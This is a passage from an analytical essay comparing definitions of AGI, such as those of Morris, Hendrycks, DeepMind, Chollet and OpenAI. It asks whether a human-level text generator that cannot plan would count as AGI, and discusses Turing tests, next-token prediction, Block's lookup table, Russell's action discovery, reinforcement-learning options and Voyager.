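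The par-human text generator would certainly qualify as an Emerging AGI, since Morris and colleagues gave that rating in 2023 to ChatGPT and similar systems, which were Competent at short essays and simple programs but at little else. Whether it would be a Competent AGI is harder to say. According to the paper, one can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Planning a house move or a dissertation is such a task. But Morris and colleagues also expect the eventual pass mark to be somewhat below 100 per cent, because individual people have weak spots and are still generally intelligent. If planning counted as one weak spot among hundreds of tasks, the text generator might pass, provided that it could also learn new skills. If most long tasks needed planning, it would fail many of them. The second possibility seems more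 likely, since the paper recommends testing with realistic, open-ended tasks, many of which would take more than one sitting.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set a much lower bar, arguing in 2023 that the best language models of the day were already AGIs. They took generality to be the essential property, and the models could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from a few examples in a prompt. By this standard, the human-level text generator is clearly AGI. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a system must also be reliable, so a model that can attempt any sum but often gets it wrong does not perform well enough.

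### Planning as one point in a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the open list of tasks with a fixed one. It defines an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It bases this standard on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities drawn from a century of test results. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 per cent each and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100 per cent means AGI.

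GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. The table lists the published scores alongside a generous estimate for a human-level text generator that handles only text, retains nothing between sessions and cannot plan or adapt.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Par-human text generator (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
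| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 53 |

The text generator therefore falls well short of AGI, but its lack of agency accounts for only two of the 47 points it misses, one for planning and one for adaptation. Most of the others are for vision, hearing and memory. If engineers added these abilities, including a lasting memory, and made its reactions faster, it could score 98 per cent. It would still not be AGI, since the definition requires 100 per cent, but most people would expect a machine with that score to be able to plan.

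Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. In their sample question, a traveller has 14 days to spend 4 in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the two travel days must each count towards two cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The facts are fixed, and a solver can answer in a single reply. GPT-5 received the full point for planning. This is good evidence that it could solve puzzles of this kind, but little evidence about whether it could organise a project lasting several years.

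The test for adaptation, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is closer to acting. A person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice was right. This is a small action-reward loop, and Legg and Hutter based their whole definition on loops of this kind. GPT-5 scored zero on the test.

Something like action discovery appears under long-term memory retrieval, in a test that asks for several solutions to a practical problem, such as getting a reluctant child to go to school. A fluent text generator would probably do well, since the test only requires listing solutions, not trying them.

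Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to systems with more agency. "Self-sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "recursive AI" can carry out all AI research and development without human input. Either might arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, infers from the structure of their tests that their definition of AGI excludes autonomous agency, but criticises the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. It seems to be, because in nearly all of the tests an examiner sets a question and the system responds.

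The weights are the weakest part of the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn that a total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would be severely limited by its "amnesia". This is nearly Martin's description of an articulate amnesiac. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. If that is right, a system that cannot plan could be crippled yet lose only one point.

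### Planning as a faculty

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework gives planning more importance. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Planning is one of the executive functions, which make goal-directed behaviour possible. Others include setting and keeping goals, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks. The paper describes planning as working out sequences of future actions to achieve a goal, perhaps by growing and pruning a tree of decisions, which is roughly how AlphaZero chooses a move.

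Generation is the ability to produce outputs, including text, speech, movements and computer commands. Burnell and colleagues observe that it can be "at least partly decoupled" from the ability to decide which output to produce. Martin's text generator is an extreme case of this. According to Burnell and colleagues, text generation in the narrow sense involves little more than correct grammar and good word choice, so a system could be excellent at it and weak in the other nine faculties. A machine that wrote acceptable legal briefs would need more than this ability, since a brief also takes knowledge and reasoning.

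To score a system, evaluators would give the same tests to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of ten faculties. There is no overall total, so a high score for writing cannot make up for a low one for planning. The paper maintains that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

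By that standard, the human-level text generator is not AGI. Its inability to plan would lower its scores for executive functions and for problem solving, which includes breaking a problem into smaller goals and planning the steps. The paper does not specify how to combine the tests within a faculty, so the generator might still score just above the median in both if evaluators averaged planning with other abilities. Evaluators could avoid this odd result by reporting planning separately.

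The verdict applies to the text generator by itself. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that judgments of a model's intelligence will then depend on the software around it. If developers built a tree search around the text generator, as Kokotajlo suggested, evaluators would be testing a different system and might reach a different verdict.

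Nobody can yet say how real systems compare, because the paper's profiles are hypothetical and several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition, lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition to create the missing tests. The framework does not treat autonomy as a faculty, so a system could have an excellent profile even if its owner only allowed it to answer questions.

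### Efficiency of learning

The definitions so far mostly measure what a system can do at the time of the test. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. A system scores higher for reaching a level of skill on tasks that differ greatly from what it has met before, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed to get there.

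By Chollet's definition, if two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had asked whether a young child, who knows far less than an adult but learns quickly, is as intelligent as the adult. They answered that intelligence is the ability to adapt as fast as a problem allows, and Chollet makes this the main requirement.

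The definition does not include planning or autonomy. It also gives little weight to fluent writing, because a language model acquires that skill by training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Learning an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples, as GPT-3 began to do, would count in the model's favour. The description of the par-human text generator does not establish whether it can do this, so the definition does not settle whether it is generally intelligent. Murray Shanahan's definition, also among the nine that Morris and colleagues review, leaves the question open too. It requires a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", and writing well does not show that a machine can do this.

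Measuring how efficiently a system learns may involve having it act. Chollet's first tests were static puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, puts systems into small interactive games without instructions.

### A single ladder from chatbots to organisations

OpenAI has also used a scale on which agency is a stage to be reached. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels of progress towards AGI:

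1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems about as well as highly educated people.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

The human-level text generator is a chatbot and, if its written arguments are as sound as a competent person's, probably a reasoner, but it is not an agent. If AGI is the top level of the scale, the text generator is three levels below it.

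OpenAI's scale combines ability and autonomy, which Google DeepMind's levels keep separate, and this makes the order of its stages questionable. A text generator that proposed good hypotheses to chemists would help with invention, as innovators do, without taking any actions on its own. A simple program that books flights takes actions for a user but need not reason well. The scale works better as a forecast of the order in which OpenAI would build these systems than as a definition of general intelligence.

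### The verdicts compared

Most of these definitions support Martin's conclusion that the text generator is not AGI, but fewer support his reason. Under OpenAI's charter and Aguirre's definition, its lack of agency is enough to disqualify it. Burnell and colleagues would disqualify it because it cannot plan, whether or not anyone gave it autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues would do so mainly because it cannot see or hear and has a poor memory, which has little to do with the dispute between Martin and Kokotajlo. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagree with Martin most clearly, because they require only generality. None of the definitions lists action discovery as a separate requirement, although Martin expected it to need its own breakthrough.

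| Definition | Planning | Autonomy | Verdict on the par-human text generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Not named | Required, as "self-control" | Not AGI |
| Legg and Hutter | Earns a higher score but not required | Not required, though the system must choose actions | Receives a score; there is no threshold for AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Implied by most paid work | Required | Not AGI |
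| Aguirre | Implied | Required | Not AGI |
| Marcus | Not named | Not named | Not AGI; it cannot cook, for example |
| Morris and colleagues | One kind of cognitive task among many | Rated on a separate scale | Emerging AGI; probably not Competent AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Not required | Not required | AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1 point in 100 | Excluded | Not AGI, mainly for lack of senses and memory |
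| Burnell and colleagues | Part of one of ten faculties | Not a faculty | Not AGI |
| Chollet | Not required | Not required | Depends on how efficiently it learns |
| OpenAI's five levels | Implied from level 3 | Expected from level 3 | Level 1 or 2 |

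## What human-level text generation means

All these verdicts assume that a text generator could reach human level and still be unable to plan. Whether this is possible depends on what "human level" means. People have used the phrase to mean predicting text as well as a person does, writing text that readers mistake for a person's, or doing any task that a person can do by writing.

### Predicting text as well as people

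Another name for a language model's loss is cross-entropy, and researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is easier to picture. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In bits (logarithms to base 2) the losses are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The perplexity is

2^2 = 4

so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 uses natural logarithms, which makes its perplexity e^1.73, or about 5.6. Gwern's assumption of 0.86 for people gives them a perplexity of about 2.4. A reader of a random web page would then, on average, have the next token narrowed down to two or three candidates, which is hard to believe.

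Human perplexity is difficult to measure because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. After GPT-3 appeared, commenters on LessWrong argued over two published indirect estimates. One was a perplexity of 12 on the 1 Billion Word benchmark, a large collection of sentences. It was based on an experiment in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). The experimenters fitted a curve relating the ratio of 3s to 0s to the perplexity of several weak language models, then extrapolated a long way to the ratio for sentences written by people. One commenter noticed that raters had called one human sentence clearly inhuman for every eight they called clearly human. If they had never made that mistake, the same method would have given humans a perplexity of 1, the score for predicting every word with certainty.

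The other substitute was LAMBADA, a test of guessing a missing word that depends on the whole passage. OpenAI had put human perplexity on it at between 1 and 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3, but cited no source. Its creators had also removed passages on which people disagreed, so the remaining ones were bound to be easy for people. A commenter still thought LAMBADA was more relevant to AI safety than random web text, because it does not reward knowing whether an author prefers "that's" or "that is".

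*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* used two online games to compare people directly with language models. In one, 60 players guessed each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent right on the same text, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every player. Seven players played for about five hours and did no better than the rest.

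The other game estimated perplexity. Each of 54 players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one from the smallest version of GPT-2, and gave odds on which was real. People did worse than that small model. Some of the gap is due to the method, since players could choose from only 11 odds, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at stating probabilities. In the guessing game, counting only whole words narrowed the gap considerably. Even so, it seems very unlikely that the best human players could beat a model as large as GPT-3.

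GPT-2, released in 2019, the year before Martin and Kokotajlo's exchange, wrote less coherently than people do. According to the paper, this is because a predictor must spread its probability over every plausible continuation, whereas a writer needs only one good one. Prediction at this level doesn't require planning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites the same result and cautions that next-token predictors may still plan badly.

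### Writing that readers mistake for a person's

Alan Turing proposed the usual test of imitation in 1950. He started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman and an interrogator, seeing only text, has to tell him from a real woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from a separate forecast Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

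*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results first circulated in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. A later experiment gave interrogators 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

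| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so all three models with personas passed, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 rather than the real person to be the human almost three times out of four. They also judged ELIZA to be the human 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that some verdicts meant little, although a few interrogators chose it because they thought no AI would be so rude.

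The persona matters to the question of planning because the researchers, not the model, worked out how to deceive the interrogators. Bergen similarly suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what that would take. A replication in Finland weakens this explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own role instructions and then tested it in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that the model would fail. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only 2 of the 23 judgements that relied on it were correct. With 36 games, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. The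 software also gave the model the length of the human's answer.

Texts from two sources can differ even when readers cannot tell them apart. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, to questions about short stories. People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's. But a simple statistical classifier, using features such as typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the two apart. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports at least 85 per cent accuracy for an automated classifier on social media replies. A claim that a machine's writing is indistinguishable from a person's therefore has to specify who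 or what is trying to distinguish them.

Imitating a person is also different from writing as well as one. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from judging a witness human because it didn't know something they expected an AI to know. A machine that wrote flawless legal briefs could therefore fail the test by writing better than people expect a human to. And a five-minute game with about eight messages is too short for a machine to carry out a long plan, so a system that could not plan might well pass.

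### Doing any task that people do by writing

Turing wanted the machine to cope with almost any field of human endeavour, which is much more than small talk. A LessWrong commenter who found the term "human-level AGI" confusing proposed a definition closer to this ambition. He suggested using the term for a system whose text can "automatically perform any task that humans can perform by writing text". If human-level text generation is defined this way, a human-level text generator is an AGI by definition.

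The standard is also very demanding in practice. People write computer code, budgets, contracts, orders to suppliers and instructions to employees. Someone who manages the construction of a hospital from a distant office might do the whole job by email over three years, and a text generator could receive the replies as part of its input. The word "automatically" rules out a person who decides what the generator should write next. The case that such a system must be able to plan has five steps:

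1. People carry out some projects lasting months or years entirely by writing.
2. Some of these projects succeed only if somebody plans them, by working out the steps in advance and revising them when something goes wrong.
3. A generator that could do any written task would write everything these projects need as well as a competent person, so a skilled judge who examined all of it would find no sign of lesser ability.
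4. If even a skilled judge cannot distinguish a system's work from a competent person's, the system is at least as competent at that work.
5. The generator is therefore at least as competent as people at projects that require planning, and cannot be a system that is unable to plan.

The fourth step is the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence", which comes from the method for forecasting AI progress in Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). One of their examples is a model that writes long, original programs indistinguishable from those on the code-sharing site GitHub, including in whether they run. Such a model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can play superbly without playing like a person.

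Barnett and Besiroglu connect this assumption to the loss through the equation

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where p is the true distribution of the text and q is the model's. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy and H(p) is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, D, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also roughly the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. Suppose D is 0.01 bits per token. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 99 per cent sure needs log2(99), or about 6.6 bits of evidence, and so has to read

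6.6 / 0.01 = 660 tokens

which is around 500 words. A human judge who extracts only a tenth of the evidence has to read ten times as much. Barnett and Besiroglu's name for the number of samples needed is k-performance. If a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would probably play at about grandmaster level, because few games last that long.

This approach compares the model with the text itself, not with how well people predict text. As D shrinks, text sampled from the model stays convincing for longer, eventually for the length of an entire project. Members of Epoch, which published the method, guessed that transformative AI would require text that stays convincing for anywhere from about 3,000 tokens (a long essay) to about 142,000 (a book).

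### Errors and hidden thinking

Critics of language models often argue that small errors build up over long outputs. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a mistake that ruins the text, the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the writer can never recover from one. People make mistakes throughout long projects and still finish them, because they notice and correct many of them. A generator could do the same by rereading its work and sending a correction, and how well real systems manage this is a matter for experiment. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* also separates errors made while writing from a failure to learn the right predictions during training, which rereading would not cure. Either problem might stop developers from building a generator that can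 do any written task. But a generator that collapsed halfway through a project would simply not meet the definition, so the objection leaves the argument's conclusion intact.

Text also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and an email to a builder may give an instruction without the month of deliberation behind it. A model that learns from finished texts could pick up their form but miss the process that produced them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites theoretical work that supports this worry. According to that work, next-token prediction cannot learn certain multi-step tasks from answers alone, but can learn them if the training text spells out each step. Hidden thinking is therefore a serious obstacle in training, though developers can reduce it by supplying the missing steps. It is a weaker objection to inferring competence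 from performance, because a problem nobody has solved before has no finished answer to imitate, and a judge can check whether the program runs or the hospital opens.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, accepts that indistinguishability would be sufficient evidence of competence, but points out that a model's output could be almost perfect most of the time and occasionally contain an obvious giveaway. Such rare mistakes matter more for planning than for style, because one wrong date in a 10,000-token schedule can ruin a project while hardly affecting the average loss. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a system can plan. The inference from indistinguishability to competence holds only if the judge checks details such as dates. Barnett and Besiroglu's judge, who has tools and unlimited time, could do this, and is much more demanding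 than the interrogators in a Turing test.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. In the passage that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) quotes, a "very large and clever team" has worked out all the replies beforehand. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored next to it. The table could contain three years of correspondence about a hospital project, with a reply ready in case any supplier went bankrupt. The machine would then manage the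 project without working anything out, so if planning means a process inside the system, a system can do a planner's work without planning.

This seems logically right, but no such machine could exist. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, of them, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^100 conversations. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) highlights this exponential growth. The table proves that some finite program could pass any Turing test of limited length, so a sceptic has to argue that every program that passes must be about as inefficient as the table.

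A machine that fits in a building has to compute most of its replies. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot answer 13 × 12. A system that answers correctly without a stored entry must have some method of multiplying. Similarly, a generator that coped with unforeseen problems for three years would need some method of working out what to do, though not necessarily a human one. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, mentions David Dowe's proposal to add a requirement to the Turing test that the machine have a compressed representation of the subject, which would exclude lookup tables. Legg and Hutter also observe that Block's objection applies to any test based only on behaviour, as most intelligence tests are.

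Block's machine succeeds at long-term planning, whereas Martin's text generator fails at it, which would become clear if someone put it in charge of a hospital project. Block's example therefore bears on whether success is enough for intelligence. It gives no reason to think that one system could complete every written project and also fail at those that need planning.

### How long the tasks are

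Whether Martin's system is possible depends mainly on the length of the text it must write. GPT-2 shows that a system can predict text better than people do without writing well or planning. It also seems possible for a system to pass as human in a short conversation without long-term planning. But if the system must do every written task that people do, however long, "human-level but unable to plan" is a contradiction.

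The contradiction disappears if the generator only has to match people on tasks of limited length. It might do any writing task that takes a person a day, including writing a plan for a whole project, and still be unable to keep the project going for a year. This is probably the closest coherent version of Martin's articulate amnesiac. It is also less stable than he supposed, because completing longer tasks requires more of the planning that the generator is meant to lack.

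## What it means to discover new actions

People plan a year-long project in units larger than a sentence, such as "get planning permission", because nobody could plan it one sentence at a time. Occasionally they have to invent a unit they have never used before. Martin expected machines to need a breakthrough about as hard as language before they could do this. He took the idea from a list of four missing abilities by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

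### Russell's four breakthroughs

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes each ability on the list as a conceptual breakthrough still needed for human-level AI. One of his examples of language comprehension is a machine that reads every document available at the end of 1973 and works out, with explanations, how the impeachment process against President Nixon would probably end. Cumulative learning means building new concepts on old ones, as physicists did for centuries before they could detect two black holes merging. On a smaller scale, a program watching people play backgammon might invent the concept of a double because it makes the rules shorter to state. Managing mental activity means choosing what to think about. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, carries out millions or billions of computations per move, all of the same kind. Russell guessed that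 Lee used a few thousand at most, but of many different kinds.

The book covers the remaining ability under the heading "Discovering actions" and mostly discusses combining small actions into large ones. Martin's phrase "action sets" puts more emphasis on situations in which nobody knows what actions are available. One of his objections to tree search also concerned such situations.

In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview about the book, Russell again listed four breakthroughs, but he replaced action discovery with planning over long time scales. He called such planning the most important of the four, as the book had called action discovery. He seems to have thought of the two as one problem, since a planner needs large actions to look far ahead. If that is right, a machine that could discover actions would already have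 most of what Martin's text generator lacks.

### From Go to a PhD

Russell explained the difficulty by comparing Go with ordinary life in a podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). A Go player can see the whole board and knows all the rules. There are a couple of hundred legal moves at any time, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. A person sees little of the world and has to learn many of its rules along the way. A person also has about 600 muscles and could in principle move each of them about ten times a second, which makes

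600 × 10 = 6,000 primitive actions a second

*Human Compatible* puts a PhD at one trillion actions. At this rate they would take

10^12 / 6,000 ≈ 167 million seconds ≈ 5.3 years

which is about how long a PhD takes in the United States, provided that every muscle keeps moving day and night. Russell admitted that the brain probably can't control muscles this quickly, so the figure is an upper limit. It does agree with his remark to getAbstract that driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions, since an hour at 6,000 a second comes to 21.6 million.

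The total depends on what one counts as an action. Suppose a single action is a setting for all 600 muscles at once, each either tensed or relaxed. The PhD then takes only 1.7 billion actions, but each is a choice among

2^600 ≈ 4 × 10^180

settings. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the number of positions in Go as 10^170, so on this way of counting a person has more choices in a tenth of a second than Go has positions. No computer could search through this one muscle movement at a time.

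People can plan far ahead because they plan in large units and fill in the details later. While writing the book, Russell knew almost exactly which keys he would press next. His plan for the rest of the day was to finish the section, have lunch, write some more and watch the World Cup final. For the months after that, he planned only to move back to Berkeley, teach a course and finish the book. With large enough units, a plan can cover years in a dozen or so steps.

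Most of these units come from other people. *Human Compatible* describes a "library" of actions that people inherit through language and culture. In 1910, anyone who wanted to travel by plane had to do research, write letters and negotiate with aviation pioneers, and could not predict the outcome. Today, "buy a plane ticket" is a single item in the library. According to Russell, AI researchers had algorithms that could construct complex plans if given the library and instructions for breaking each large action into smaller ones, but they lacked a method for building the library.

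Russell's test case is a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. An engineer can easily train it to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head further from the ground, but then the engineer already knows what standing up is. Russell wanted the robot to find out for itself that standing up is useful because a standing robot can walk, run, shake hands and see over walls.

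Martin was more pessimistic about this than Russell had been in the book. Russell thought the advance could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". This is closer to Kokotajlo's expectation that developers might turn a predictor into an agent fairly easily. But Russell did not expect larger systems alone to produce the advance. In the podcast he said he smiled at proposals to surpass human intelligence by making deep learning systems a thousand times larger. In 2022 he still thought that making decisions over long time scales required a conceptual breakthrough.

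### Options

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of Russell's large actions. Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The designer fixes the actions beforehand. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, showed how to add larger actions to such a process. They called them options, and each has three parts:

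- the states in which the option may start
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions while the option is running
- a probability, for each state, that the option stops there.

An agent could have an option for buying a plane ticket. The option can start whenever the agent has money and an internet connection. Its policy is to search for flights, compare them and pay, and the option ends when the confirmation arrives or the bank refuses the card. The policy can use smaller options, such as logging in to a website. A planner can treat the option as a single action once it can predict roughly how long the option will take, how much reward it will collect and where it will end.

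This can make planning far cheaper. If an agent has ten actions and looks 12 steps ahead, it has 10^12 sequences to consider. If it has ten options that each last four steps, it covers the same period with three choices, and there are only

10^3 = 1,000

sequences. The drawback is that it can only find plans made up of those ten options. Sutton, Precup and Singh illustrated the benefit with a grid divided into four rooms, where each option took the agent to a doorway. With single steps, the planner worked out the value of the grid's squares by spreading information outwards from the goal one square at a time. With options, the information spread a room at a time.

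An option changes how likely an agent is to find a long sequence of actions that works, and whether it can reuse that sequence. It doesn't enable the agent to do anything it couldn't have done with its basic actions.

Learning an option is fairly easy once somebody has chosen its goal. A programmer can reward the agent for reaching the doorway, as the engineer rewards the robot for raising its head. Getting the agent to choose the goal is harder. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning*, had it look for bottlenecks, places that successful attempts pass through and unsuccessful ones tend to miss. In the four rooms, these are the doorways. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, used no separate goals and adjusted the options' policies and stopping rules together to earn more reward on the main task. Options trained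 this way tend to shrink to a single step, so the method includes a term that discourages stopping. The underlying problem is that the reward for one task contains little information about what would be useful in others, and a skill like standing up is worth learning mainly because it helps with so many tasks.

### Three meanings of "new action"

People use "discovering a new action" for three different achievements, and a system may be good at one and bad at another.

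- A new means: something becomes possible that was not possible before, usually because somebody has built a tool, a machine or a program. The first airlines made it possible to buy a plane ticket.
- A new combination: someone puts old actions together into a larger one that can be used again. Standing up is a new combination of motor commands, and every learned option is a new combination too.
- A newly learned effect: the action was available all along, but nobody had told the agent what it did. An example is an unlabelled switch in a rented flat.

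In practice, these kinds of discovery often occur together. Someone who discovers that a phone can scan documents has learned an effect, and may then combine scanning with other steps into a routine for filing receipts. Russell's robot mostly needs new combinations, although it also has to learn what each current does to each motor. Martin's worry about situations where the available actions are unknown and keep changing also concerns effects and means.

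### Text as a set of actions

A text generator's basic actions are its tokens, and they never change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of 100 tokens (about 75 English words) is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

A rough count of the possible games of Go, with 200 choices at each of 200 moves, gives

200^200 ≈ 10^460

The two numbers are close by the standards of such calculations, and programs play Go better than any human. So the number of possible messages doesn't explain why a text generator fails to act well.

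Most of those messages are gibberish, and a language model is very good at ruling out gibberish. Over 100 tokens, GPT-3's perplexity of 5.6 leaves about

5.6^100 ≈ 10^75

plausible messages. That is still far too many to try one by one, so a planner has to think in units larger than the token.

Russell's account supports the case for a text generator more than Martin allowed. If we inherit the library of large actions through language, a machine that has learned from most of what people have written has learned a large part of that library. It can name thousands of large actions and describe roughly how to carry out each one. Russell said on the podcast that vocabulary is an enormous resource for planning. Someone who decides at the age of 12 to understand the laws of physics can make a workable plan because the language contains "doing a PhD", "take a course" and "read a book". Language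 and action discovery are therefore less separate than the list suggests, which counts against Martin's second premise.

But the library's description of how people usually get planning permission may not suit a particular council with a particular objection. Reading also can't directly supply the actions Russell wanted machines to discover, which have no name in any language because no human has discovered them yet.

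A generator can make all three kinds of discovery through text, with some help from other software. Developers can give it a new means by connecting it to a web browser. It can also create one itself by writing a program that does something no existing program does, as long as a computer will run the program. It can make a new combination by writing out a procedure, naming it and reusing it. It can learn an effect by sending an unfamiliar command and reading what comes back. But it needs something that responds to its text and somewhere to store what it finds out. Without that storage, a generator that retains nothing between sessions, like Martin's articulate amnesiac, might make the same discovery in every session.

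### Skills that models write for themselves

Voyager, a system for playing the video game Minecraft, was an early demonstration that a language model with somewhere to store its discoveries could build up a library. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) described it in *Voyager*. They used GPT-4 without any further training and had it repeat a simple cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making a stone pickaxe.
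2. It writes a short program to carry out the task, and the game runs the program.
3. If the program fails, GPT-4 reads the error messages and a description of what happened in the game, and tries again.
4. When another call to GPT-4 judges that the task is done, the software saves the program with a description of what it does. Later programs can use it.

Wang and colleagues found that Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as the earlier methods they compared it with. Without its library of saved programs, its progress tended to level off. In a new Minecraft world, Voyager could use the saved programs on tasks it had not met before.

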